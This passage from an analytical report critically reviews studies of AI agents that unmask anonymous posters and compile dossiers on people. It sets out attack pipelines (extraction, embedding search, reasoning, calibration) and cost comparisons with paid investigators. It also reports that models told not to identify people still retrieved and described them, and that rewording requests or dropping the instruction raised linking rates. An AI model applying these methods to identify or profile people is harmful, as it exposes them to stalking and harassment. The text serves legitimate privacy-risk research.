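Wen and Li's rule of repeated agreement deals with another kind of error. Of the 72 transcripts that the direct search linked to a named person, 30 failed the rule, so the agent's confidence in a single run is a poor reason to believe its answer. But the rule only tests whether an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. A wrong name that comes up at random in one run out of five has about a 3% chance of appearing in at least three of four runs. A wrong name that comes up in nine runs out of ten, perhaps because the colleague with the web page always ranks first, has a 95%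 chance. The rule also discards some correct answers. A right name that the agent finds in half its runs will pass less than a third of the time. The 43 could therefore be too high or too low. Wen and Li call these matches "verified", but acknowledge that the word means only that a match passed their procedure.

Confirming a match requires evidence from outside the transcript. Li sent Anthropic a few examples to verify, but the reply Li describes was about consent, not whether the names were right. Whoever holds the participants' identities could check a list of proposed names and return only the number that were correct, so the researchers would learn their precision without learning which matches to trust. Ko and colleagues gave an agent masked ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, which had at most 12 possible users. The agent identified one person, whom they could confirm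 from the group's membership. One confirmed case among 30 conversations is too little to estimate a useful rate, but it is firmer evidence than a plausible match to a stranger.

### The claim about hours

Lermen and colleagues write in their abstract that their agent identifies people at high precision, "matching what would take hours for a dedicated human investigator". In the introduction, they write more cautiously that the work "could" take hours. In the conference version of the abstract, the comparison applies only to the Anthropic interviews. The claim matters because it is the paper's only direct statement about how the open-web agent compares with a person.

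The paper, including its appendices, contains no timed human comparison. The researchers wanted the task to be "nontrivial for a motivated human", but they used people only to check the answers, not to attempt the task. They also don't report run times for the open-web agent, although "minutes" is plausible given Li's four minutes per attempt. Li describes the manual version as time-consuming and dependent on expertise, but didn't time it either.

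"Hours" is a reasonable guess, but it could be too high or too low. A scientist in the interviewee's field might recognise the project and find the paper in two minutes, while someone with no scientific training might search for days and still fail. Researchers would also have to compare the agent and a person at the same success rate before saying that the agent matches the person. Nobody knows whether people would ever identify 67% of the Hacker News users with 90% of their identifications correct.

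A small experiment could have supported the claim. The researchers could have picked 40 of the 338 Hacker News users at random and asked people with stated experience to identify them using ordinary search tools and no AI. Participants could have abstained, and the researchers would have recorded every answer, the time it was given and when anyone gave up. The targets had already published their names, so the experiment would have exposed little about them. At two hours per target and $50 an hour, it would have cost $4,000. That is a small sum for a research project, but the agent experiments cost less than $2,000 in total.

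The comparison would also depend on what the human participants were given to start with. The agent began with a summary that a language model had written from the target's posts. Giving participants the same summary would compare only how well they and the agent search. Giving them the posts instead would be closer to what an investigator does, but they might spend an hour reading before searching, so the time and cost of writing the summaries would have to be included in the agent's totals.

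Failed searches would affect the answer at least as much. Suppose people identified 8 of 20 targets after two hours each and gave up on the other 12 after four hours each. They would have spent 64 hours in total, or eight hours per name identified. The agent needed about one and a half attempts per correct name on Hacker News, or about six minutes if each attempt took four minutes. It would be 30 times faster than these people counting only successful searches, and 80 times faster with failures included on both sides. "Hours" could mean either two hours or eight, so it can't show how much time the agent saves.

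Paleka and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, later paid professional investigators for a comparison. Those investigators compiled facts about people whose names they already had, so no one has yet measured how long it takes a person to identify who is behind an account like Saltmarsh.

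## Experiments that change one component at a time

An agent that identifies a stranger from their posts relies on a language model, a search engine, what the model memorised in training, and matching methods that may be older than the rest. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see what it contributed. Lermen and colleagues could not run ablations on their open-web agent, so they also built a system whose stages they could swap one at a time. Other researchers have switched off the search engine or compared a language model with an older algorithm on the same data.

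### The Netflix Prize method

The standard older algorithm comes from an attack on film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better recommendation system. It removed the names and told subscribers that they probably couldn't find themselves reliably in the data even if they knew all their own ratings. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger who knew far less about a subscriber's ratings could often find that subscriber in the data.

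The attacker starts with a few films that the target has rated, along with rough scores and dates, perhaps from a chat at work. The algorithm compares these with every record in the dataset and gives each record a score:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\log n_i}$$

Here $s_i$ measures how well the record agrees with what the attacker knows about film $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of subscribers who rated that film. Dividing by the logarithm gives obscure films more weight. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000, for the same reason that a third place at a honey show helps more to identify Saltmarsh than a missed ferry does.

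The algorithm then checks whether the highest-scoring record stands out. It divides the gap between the two highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, and abstains if the result is below 1.5. To test the abstentions, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's own record and ran the search again. The algorithm usually reported correctly that the target was missing.

Eight ratings with dates accurate to 14 days were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried to match a few dozen IMDb users and found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2. They had no way to confirm the two matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

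The idea that several facts can together identify a person, even if none does so alone, was not new even then. Looking back a decade later in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace it back at least 60 years. Researchers have since applied it to location records, credit card data and browsing histories. But the Netflix algorithm needs records with matching columns, and Saltmarsh's posts have no such columns.

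### The same ratings, matched by an agent

Ko and colleagues reran the Netflix attack with language-model agents in place of the algorithm. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave the agent two to eight of the target's ratings. To imitate imperfect knowledge, they moved about half the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agents could run code but could not search the web. The table shows the share of targets that each method matched correctly. The agents' results are averages over three pools.

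| Ratings known | Algorithm, 14-day tolerance | Algorithm, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

The paper's main comparison, in the hardest case, is 79.2% for GPT-5 against 56.0% for the algorithm with a 14-day tolerance. This slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because that version of the algorithm treats a correct film as a mismatch whenever the added noise moved its date by more than 14 days, which happened about a third of the time. With a 21-day tolerance, GPT-5's lead falls from 23 points to 19. Claude 4.5 did worse than both versions of the algorithm, and its results varied widely from pool to pool, so the gain is specific to GPT-5 and not general to language models. Once the attacker knows four or more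 ratings, GPT-5 leads the better version of the algorithm by three points at most.

The agents did save expert work. Narayanan and Shmatikov chose their weights and tolerances by hand, while the agents received only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. This saving could matter a lot to someone who can't program. But because the agents could run code, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 compared the records by reading them or wrote its own matching algorithm.

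### Four stages for ordinary prose

The staged system that Lermen and colleagues built applies the logic of the Netflix attack to text.

- **Extract:** a language model condenses a person's posts into a short profile of facts such as their job, region and hobbies.
- **Search:** the system turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the nearest candidates.
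- **Reason:** a language model reads this shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate or abstains. In some versions a stronger model then checks the pick.
- **Calibrate:** the system gives each match a confidence score, so that an attacker can decide how sure to be before naming anyone.

Raising the confidence threshold improves precision and lowers recall, so Lermen and colleagues could measure recall at any chosen precision.

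In the main test, the system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Every person had an account in the pool. A stalker would search in the same direction, starting with a known person and looking for their anonymous account. For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix deanonymization algorithm to use 332 professional attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

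| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the algorithm found about one of the 987 people, embedding search found 43, and the full system found 445. Reasoning helps more when the attacker is more careful to avoid wrong matches. It adds 41 percentage points at 99% precision and 28 at 90%.

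The step from 4.4% to 45.1% also changes two components at once, the choice of candidate and the confidence score. Without the reasoning stage, the system computes confidence from the gap between the two nearest candidates, much as the Netflix algorithm does. The reasoning stage replaces this with a score from the language model. Some of the 41-point gain may therefore come from better choices, and some from confidence scores that better separate correct matches from incorrect ones.

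The 0.1% baseline doesn't represent an attacker without AI, because the algorithm relied on a language model to extract the attributes from the Hacker News posts. The algorithm also had less information than the full system, since its 332 professional attributes leave out most hobbies and personal circumstances. Even with no confidence threshold, it ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people.

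The table shows what language models add to one older algorithm, which may not be the best one available. Lermen and colleagues didn't include a baseline based on writing style. *Back-to-basics approach can match or outperform AI in language analysis* (Stafford, 2026) reports that one such method, LambdaG, which identifies authors from their grammar and sentence construction, matched or beat leading AI systems on most of the datasets its developers tried. Methods like this may work poorly with 89,000 candidates, though, since the best-known series of authorship tests uses collections of around 100 authors.

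The 45.1% figure is also less stable than its 42% to 48% confidence interval suggests. In their discussion of pool size, Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% for what appears to be the same test, without explaining the difference. The results may differ because 99% precision allows only four wrong names for 445 correct ones, so a couple of confident mistakes can change the result by many percentage points.

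### Splitting one person's posts in two

Two further tests used the split posting histories of Reddit users, so they didn't depend on people who had named themselves.

The first experiment used 9,781 people who had written about films both in Reddit's main film community and in smaller ones. The Netflix-style algorithm and the newer system worked from the same language-model-extracted list of films, ratings and dates, so the comparison isolates the matching better than the LinkedIn test does. At 99% precision, the full system found 2.8% of people and the Netflix-style algorithm found none. How much people wrote mattered far more than the choice of method. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both the main community and the smaller ones, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

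In the other test, Lermen and colleagues split 5,000 people's comments by date, with a year's gap between the halves, and put the later halves in a pool of 10,000. They added the stages one by one, which separates the effect of reasoning from that of calibration.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style algorithm | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
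| Search, then choosing from a shortlist | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, then sorting the matches | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the sorting step, a language model compares proposed matches two at a time to rank them from most to least convincing. At 99% precision, choosing from the shortlist adds 4 points and sorting adds 18, so most of the gain comes from telling good matches from bad ones. The same may be true of the LinkedIn test, which doesn't separate the two effects.

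In the film test, however, sorting reduced recall at 99% precision from 3.1% to 0.7%. A strong model had already scored those matches, and a weaker one did the sorting. A component's effect depends on the components around it, so the 18 points can't be carried over to another system. Sorting also needs a large batch of targets to compare with one another, so it would help someone unmasking a whole forum but not a stalker looking for one person.

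### Larger pools and missing people

The number of candidates also affects the result. Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller pools and drew a trend line through the results to estimate recall for larger ones.

| Candidates | Embedding search | Search and reasoning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% | Measured |
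| 1 million | 12.1% | 45.1% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | 0% | 27.4% | Extrapolated |

*Recall at 90% precision.*

On this trend, the full system loses about 9 points with every tenfold increase in the pool, and embedding search loses about 14. The last row describes a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any the researchers tested. The zero in that row also results from the method, because any falling straight line eventually reaches zero. For the Reddit comments split by date, Lermen and colleagues extrapolate from pools of 10,000 or fewer to about 35% recall among a million candidates, an estimate they call coarse.

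These figures all assume that the target is somewhere in the pool. The earlier formula for precision also covers targets who have no match. Suppose that recall is 0.5, that the system gives a wrong name for 2% of targets with a match, and that it gives any name at all, a false alarm, for 2% of those without one. At a match rate of $\pi$, precision is then $0.5\pi / (0.5\pi + 0.02)$.

| Match rate | Correct names per 10,000 targets | Wrong names | Precision |
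|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 96% |
| 10% | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| 1% | 50 | 200 | 20% |

The number of wrong names stays at 200 while the number of correct names falls. On a forum where only one user in a hundred has a profile to match, a system that looks excellent when everyone is in the pool would give four wrong names for every correct one.

An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold. For the comments split by date, Lermen and colleagues report that a version without sorting keeps at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. They calculated this from about 5,000 targets with a match and 5,000 without. At such a low match rate, one false alarm among the 5,000 would limit precision to about 33% even with perfect recall, so the result must come from a threshold at which the system raised no false alarms. But a system with a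 false-alarm rate of about 0.06% could also raise none in 5,000 trials, and at 9% recall its precision would be below 2%. The claim could be right, but establishing it would take a far larger test.

### Finding candidates on the web

The staged system always received a pool of candidates to search, but on the open web an agent has to come up with the candidates itself. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave an agent 1,000 news articles without bylines and asked it to list possible authors. Its list of 20 candidates included the true author for 1.2% of the articles when it used web search and the model's own knowledge, and for 78.1% when it had a prepared database of journalists and their writing. Allowing 100 candidates raised the figures to 21.1% and 93.1%.

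The database's success is unsurprising because it contained most of the authors. The experiment does show how much work a ready-made pool of candidates saves. A model can't pick someone who isn't on its list, however well it reasons. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and newer models are much better at searching.

Wen and Li tested several of those newer models in AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, published in October 2026. A language model wrote each interview around public details about a real person, so the right name is known, unlike in the real interviews that several teams had searched. Wen and Li ran 15 model configurations on the interviews and tested four of the models both with and without web search. The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews.

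### Memory and search

Without search, three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15% to 28% of the people from memory. A fourth model, GPT-4.1 Mini, identified 2.8%. Two of the three, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best with search, so search added somewhere between 19 and 33 percentage points to their results.

Agents sometimes guessed the name themselves and used search to corroborate it. Wen and Li distinguished corroboration from discovery, where search supplied the name, by checking whether the name first appeared in one of the agent's queries or in a search result. Kimi K3 reached the right answer through corroboration in 22% of interviews and through discovery in 19%. When Wen and Li reran these interviews without search, the model still got 81% of the corroboration group right, but only 25% of the discovery group. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's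 GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort relied on discovery three to five times as often as on corroboration. Models with almost the same accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of it without search.

Search made Kimi K3's answers more useful even when the model had already guessed the name. Without search, the share of interviews in which it gave a name with high confidence fell from 39% to 12%, although those names were about as likely to be correct. With search, an attacker who acts only on confident answers would have a name to act on in roughly three times as many interviews.

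Researchers can't remove what a model memorised in training the way they can remove its search engine. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain their results, because more reasoning effort improved them. This is weak evidence, since extra reasoning might also help a model recall what it has memorised. Testing the model on people who had no public presence until after its training data ended would better isolate the effect of memorisation.

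What a model remembers from training probably matters less for someone like Saltmarsh than for the people in AgentDoxx. Wen and Li found the AgentDoxx subjects on a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions from the public. Journalists, filmmakers and company heads or founders make up 43% of the sample, and many of them appear on pages that a model could have seen in training. Results also varied by profession. Averaged over the configurations, confident answers correctly identified 51% of professors but 6% of actors, perhaps because a professor's publications point to one person, while a large cast shares a film's credits.

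### The retrieval bottleneck

When the target's name appeared in a search result, the agents identified the person 91% of the time. Even with the best configuration, the name appeared in only 53% of interviews. Wen and Li conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, and these figures support that conclusion. Perfect judgement of the pages already found would raise the best configuration's identification rate by about five percentage points, while a search that always found the right page could raise it far more.

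The retrieval rate also depends on the model, not just the search engine. All the configurations used the same search engine, yet their retrieval rates differed by a factor of two. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort increased its retrieval rate from 42% to 53% and its accuracy from 39% to 48%. A model that reasons better writes better queries, and one that remembers a name can search for it. The interviews in which retrieval failed are probably also harder, so a better search engine might not lead to correct answers on 91% of them.

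Searching longer did not reliably improve accuracy. The five best configurations averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview, with almost identical accuracy. An estimate of the time that agents in general save could therefore be off by a factor of six, depending on which model the researcher chose.

The models were also fairly good at identifying which of their answers were reliable. Many offered several names per interview, so most of the names were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the confident answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker can apply this filter with little extra effort, but the confidence threshold has to be set separately for each model. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "very high" were right 97% of the time, while those it rated "high" were right 44% of the time. Removing search from DeepSeek-V4 Flash cut the precision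 of its most confident answers from 99% to 55%. All of these figures assume a match rate of 100%, because everyone in AgentDoxx has a page on the web.

### What a model can do and what it will do

A model that names nobody may be unable or unwilling to identify the target. Wen and Li separated these cases by adding an instruction not to identify anyone. They ran 12 configurations on 143 interviews, chosen from those that at least one configuration had solved. With the instruction, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%.

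The models' ability to find people fell by much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 97% to zero, but the target's name still appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Scoring only the final answers would have made the model look harmless. Across all configurations, the name had turned up in 37% of the cases where the model declined to give one. In 58% of those cases, the model still described the person, sometimes in enough detail to identify them. The instruction's effect also varied between models. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy at minimal effort dropped only from 62% to 58%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly.

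The wording of a request can have a similar effect. For InferLink, the benchmark that accompanies their Netflix experiment, Ko and colleagues wrote pairs of small tables, one with identified records and one with anonymous records. Exactly one person appears in both. GPT-5 linked that person's records in 13% of cases when the request was an ordinary business question about the data, and in 85% when the request was to find anyone who appeared in both tables. The tables were the same for both requests, so the difference can't be due to ability.

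Ko and colleagues also counted refusals, which allows a rough correction for them. On tables of places and times, GPT-5 succeeded in 90% of cases when asked to find any overlap and in 65% when asked to find a particular person. It refused a quarter of the requests to find a particular person, and succeeded in 87% of those it attempted. With only 20 cases per condition this is approximate, but it suggests that naming a target lowered the success rate mostly through refusals rather than reduced ability.

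Kimi K3 identified 97% of the 143 people without the privacy instruction and 7% with it. The rate without the instruction is the better guide to what a harasser could do with a downloaded model, since they can leave the instruction out. Someone who gives up when a commercial chatbot refuses gains only from the requests it answers.

### From components to people

None of these experiments asked a person to identify anyone. The 0.1% in the LinkedIn test is an algorithm's score, and a person looking for Saltmarsh's owner would not rate 89,000 accounts on 332 attributes. An ablation compares a system with the same system without one part, while marginal uplift compares it with what the user would otherwise have done, so the two results can differ greatly. The table compares the measured results at 99% precision (4% with embedding search and 45% with reasoning) with three invented human success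 rates at the same precision.

| Person's success rate | Gain from adding reasoning | Gain from replacing the person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41 points | 40 points |
| 40% | 41 points | 5 points |
| 60% | 41 points | −15 points |

An ablation can still show which human work a system replaces. In the LinkedIn test, the reasoning stage reads a shortlist of 100 accounts for each of the 987 people. Someone who spent a minute on each account would need 1,645 hours to do the same, which is most of a working year. For a single target, they would need less than two hours and might choose as well as the model does. The stage that looks most valuable in the ablation may therefore save much less work for a stalker with one target than for someone trying to identify many people.

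Researchers could test this by giving people the same shortlists and recording their choices, confidence and time. A person would then do one stage while the others stayed constant. But because an embedding search would have made the shortlists, the results would not measure how long people take to find the candidates themselves. Measuring that requires people to attempt the whole task.

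## Agents compared with paid investigators

Paleka and colleagues paid private investigators to attempt the whole task of researching real volunteers, gave an agent the same questions, and compared the costs. Lermen and colleagues made no such comparison for their open-web agent.

The study came out on 1 December 2026 and has two parts. In the first, the investigators and the agent answered set questions about seven volunteers. In the second, the agent wrote long dossiers on a larger group of volunteers, who then rated the dossiers about themselves. Only the first part measures how much an agent saves, because in the second the volunteers guessed how long a person would have needed.

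The agent starts with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name, so the study tests its ability to compile dossiers, not to deanonymize people. It did link some volunteers to their anonymous accounts, but the main results don't measure how reliably it can do this.

### Eighty-eight questions

The three investigators charged an average of $72 an hour, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). The 88 questions covered the volunteers' families, romantic relationships, homes and other details of their lives. The investigators spent about four hours on each volunteer and answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78% for $70.

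Asking the agent and the investigator the same fixed questions makes their results easier to compare than open-ended dossiers, which might cover different facts. Volunteers also know most of the answers about themselves, so they can supply most of the answer key, which in the Reddit studies consisted of researchers' guesses.

The first two rows of this table give the study's results. The other rows follow from the average of 12.6 questions per volunteer, if every question counts equally.

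| | Investigators | Agent, small budget | Agent, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per volunteer | $284 | $16 | $70 |
| Questions answered correctly | 55% | 55% | 78% |
| Correct answers per volunteer | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Cost per correct answer | $41 | $2.30 | $7.10 |

The roughly 18-fold saving is $284 divided by $16. The agent's later answers cost much more than its early ones. Going from $16 to $70 buys about three more answers per volunteer, at $19 each. That is eight times the earlier price but less than half the investigators' average cost per answer.

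These scores are closer to recall than to precision. An investigator who answers 55% of the questions correctly and leaves the rest blank gets the same score as one who answers the rest incorrectly, though a client would much prefer the first. If the agent and the investigators give different numbers of wrong answers, that could change which is the better value.

The investigators' $284 is almost entirely fees, since four hours at $72 comes to $288. A professional's hourly rate normally has to cover database subscriptions too. Someone also has to start the agent and read its output. Ten minutes of this at the investigators' rate would add $12 to the agent's $16, so the investigators would cost about 10 times as much as the agent instead of 18. At the larger budget, the same ten minutes would hardly matter.

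### A person with any tools

The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases, and AI services, so the study compares an agent working alone with a person who can use nearly anything online. This is a demanding baseline, and the gap between the two can't be explained by the investigators lacking a data broker or chat assistant. The agent could also query commercial databases, including services that search leaked data.

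How to interpret the 18-fold saving still depends on how much the investigators relied on AI. Suppose a professional would need eight hours to reach 55% without AI and four hours with a chat assistant. The agent would then be 18 times cheaper than the professional with AI and 36 times cheaper than the professional without it. If the investigators hardly used the AI services, the saving over traditional methods would be closer to 18-fold. To determine which case applies, a researcher would have to record what the investigators used or bar some of them from using AI.

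The study also doesn't give the agent to an investigator, so it measures how well the agent replaces an investigator, not how much it helps one. For the $284 that an investigation cost, a detective could run the agent at its larger budget and still have three hours to check its answers and look for the ones it missed. This might comfortably beat 78%, but it might also do badly if the detective rejected correct answers.

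Someone who wants the same saving would need a similar agent, and the researchers have not released theirs, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. A stalker who can't build one would have to ask a commercial assistant, which may refuse. Paleka and colleagues want AI developers to test for this kind of profiling before releasing a model, as they already do for hacking. Among the volunteers, 42% thought assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

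### No phone calls or visits

Investigators in the study had to work online, so they could not phone people, interview witnesses or visit places. Antipov reports that they also lacked some offline sources. These limits put them at a disadvantage compared with their normal work. For example, it could take all afternoon to find out online whether a couple has separated, when a neighbour might be able to answer immediately.

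If phone calls had let the investigators answer two more questions per volunteer in the same four hours, their score would have risen from 55% to 71%. The agent passed that score at a cost of between $16 and $70, so it would have been 4 to 18 times cheaper. Calls might help less than this, or take so long that the investigators would have less time for everything else.

Whether the comparison should include an investigator's phone calls depends on who wants the information. A client choosing between a detective and an agent should count everything the detective can do. Someone compiling dossiers on a thousand people won't call all their relatives, and a stalker may avoid calls because a relative might tell the target. For these users, a baseline limited to online research is reasonable.

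### After four hours

The agent answered 15 questions, or 17% of the total, that none of the investigators had answered. The investigators stopped after about four hours and might have answered these questions with more time, so the result doesn't establish that the agent can find things that people can't. Some of the answers could also depend on technical methods that the investigators didn't know, in which case more time alone wouldn't have helped.

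The exact saving at 78% is unknown for the same reason. The investigators had spent $284 without reaching that score, so the agent was at least 4 times cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on what they would have scored with more time. The next table shows three invented curves for human investigators, all of which reach 55% after four hours. They have the same shape as the curve in the earlier discussion of cost and success, but level off at different scores.

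| Highest score people can reach | Score after 1 hour | Hours to reach 78% | Cost of reaching 78% | Agent's saving at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 8.5 | $614 | 9 times |
| 80% | 20% | 12.7 | $913 | 13 times |
| 60% | 28% | Never | No finite cost | Unlimited |

In the first case, the agent mainly saves a second day of work, while in the last it finds facts that these investigators would not find however long they searched. A single average score at four hours is consistent with both. Letting the investigators continue on even two or three of the volunteers would have helped to distinguish between them.

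The saving calculated at 55% could itself be too high. If the investigators found nearly all their answers in the first three hours and nothing in the fourth, they reached 55% for about $216, and the agent was 13.5 times cheaper. But they may still have been finding answers quickly when they stopped. The times at which they found each answer would show which happened.

### Seven people are a small sample

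The 88 questions concern only seven people, and questions about the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than 88 independent questions would. Someone with a rare surname and talkative relatives may be easy to research on every point, while there may be almost nothing to find about someone with a common name and no public profiles.

Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent questions would carry the same information. With $n$ questions in total, $m$ questions per person and a correlation of $r$ between the results for the same person, the effective number is

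$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here $n$ is 88 and $m$ is about 12.6. Assuming $r$ is 0.2, the 88 questions provide as much information as about 27 independent ones. The table shows how the uncertainty in the investigators' 55% grows with the correlation.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of questions | 95% range for a score of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 45% to 65% |
| 0.1 | 41 | 40% to 70% |
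| 0.2 | 27 | 36% to 74% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 28% to 82% |

Even these ranges are a little too narrow, because the usual approximation works poorly with only seven people. Asking more questions about the same seven would barely help. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand questions about each person would give only as much information as 35 independent questions. Two questions about each of 44 people, again 88 in total, would give as much as 73.

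The gap between the agent's score and the investigators' is somewhat more certain than either score alone. Both worked on the same volunteers, so an unusually easy volunteer would raise both scores and affect the gap less. At its larger budget, the agent led by 23 points. If we assume that only the agent was right on 28% of the questions and only the investigators on 5%, the 95% range for that lead would be about 12 to 34 points with independent questions, or about 3 to 43 points if the differences had a correlation of 0.2 within each volunteer. The agent probably does better than these investigators at that budget, but its lead could be small.

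There were also only three investigators, so one person's skill could noticeably change the average. If they had scored 40%, 55% and 70%, replacing the weakest with someone who scored 70% would raise the average from 55% to 65%. Asking more questions would not correct for having hired an unusually weak or strong trio.

The evidence that the agent is cheaper is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure. To match its $16, the investigators would have had to reach 55% in about 13 minutes per volunteer, and nothing about the sample size makes that likely. But it would not be very surprising if the agent were really 8 or 40 times cheaper, so a risk estimate that uses 18 should be repeated with values like these.

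### Dossiers at $100 each

In the second part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, who had given informed consent. Each cost roughly $100. According to 爱范儿, the average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent occasionally found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses.

Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the dossier's accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings. About 80% thought at least one finding would have been extremely hard to uncover, and 27% thought the information could do serious harm.

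The other 50 or so volunteers may have had different experiences. Reading 12,800 words takes most of an hour, and someone whose dossier was thin or dull may not have finished it. The 80% would fall to about 51% if none of the missing volunteers would have reported a finding that was hard to uncover, and rise to about 87% if all of them would have. So at least half of the volunteers had such a finding, whatever the missing answers would have been.

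Nearly all the volunteers who replied, 97%, also found at least one error. This sounds hard to square with a rating of 8.2, but a long dossier gives the agent many chances to be wrong. A detailed check of the material on 20 volunteers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were uncertain. If a dossier contains $n$ claims and each has a 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is

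$$1 - 0.97^{\,n}$$

This reaches 97% at about 115 claims, or one claim for every 111 words. The real dossiers may well be denser. At one claim for every 50 words, a dossier would contain 256 claims, about eight of them false.

Eight errors in 256 claims can still be serious, because some errors matter more than others. In one dossier, the agent mistook a Facebook page made by a family for its cat for the page of a volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer thought could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements that volunteers assessed could do serious harm. At eight errors per dossier, that would be about one potentially serious falsehood for each person profiled.

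The 3% error rate could also understate how often the most sensitive claims are wrong, and those are the claims that would mostly interest a blackmailer or a tabloid. Most of a dossier consists of facts that are easy to check, such as employers and schools. If four of the eight errors were among the 20 most sensitive claims, one in five of those claims would be false, even though the dossier as a whole is 97% accurate.

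Volunteers can judge many of these claims well because they know their own lives. They know less about what their relatives have done, and they can forget things, as some of the census intruders did. A stranger reading the dossier is much less able to judge the claims, and might believe that the cat is its owner's sister and try to find her.

In a small side experiment, the researchers planted false information about one volunteer to see whether it would mislead the agent or waste its budget. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements and changed a few details on social media and LinkedIn. The agent concluded that the person was deliberately leaving misleading information. Only the girlfriend had any effect. Checking on her used an extra 5% of the budget, or $5 on a $100 dossier, which wouldn't deter many attackers. One volunteer is too few to show that decoys never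 work, especially since these were mild and easy to reverse.

### Thirty hours by the volunteers' own estimate

Volunteers also estimated how long a person would need to produce a comparable dossier. Their median answer was 30 hours, and Antipov reports that 12% doubted that a specialist could produce one at all. At the investigators' rate, 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the agent.

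That is close to the 18-fold saving in the first part of the study but does little to confirm it, because the two figures describe different work and the 22-fold figure depends entirely on the volunteers' guess. If the true time were 10 hours, the saving would be about 7-fold, and at 60 hours, about 43-fold. The 50-fold saving that Du and colleagues reported has the same weakness.

Volunteers may misjudge how hard it was to compile a dossier about them, because few people have ever carried out an investigation and the volunteers saw only the finished text, not the searches that failed. A volunteer who knows that a cousin once posted a photograph of the family home may think anyone could find it quickly. Another, alarmed to see an old secret in print, may imagine a detective spending a week on it. These errors push in opposite directions, so the estimate isn't obviously too high or too low.

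The volunteers were also estimating the work for a document that few clients would order. At an assumed 1,000 words an hour, a person would need about 13 hours just to write 12,800 words, nearly half of the estimated total. An investigator could leave most of that text out and report the answers on two pages. Writing adds almost nothing to an agent's cost, so a comparison based on long dossiers includes a saving on prose that the client may not have wanted.

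A timed run fixes the task and records what the person achieved, including any failures. The volunteers' estimate includes no success rate, so a person working for thirty hours might produce a dossier half as complete as the agent's, or one with fewer errors. The four-hour investigations are therefore better evidence of the saving, despite covering only seven people. The estimate is more useful as a record of how the volunteers saw their own privacy. Most of them had apparently assumed that finding all this would take somebody most of a working week.

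The researchers could have tested the volunteers' judgement by asking the seven people in the first part to guess how long their own investigations took. If those seven had typically guessed eight hours for investigations that took four, there would be reason to halve the figure of 30.

### Research for a phishing email

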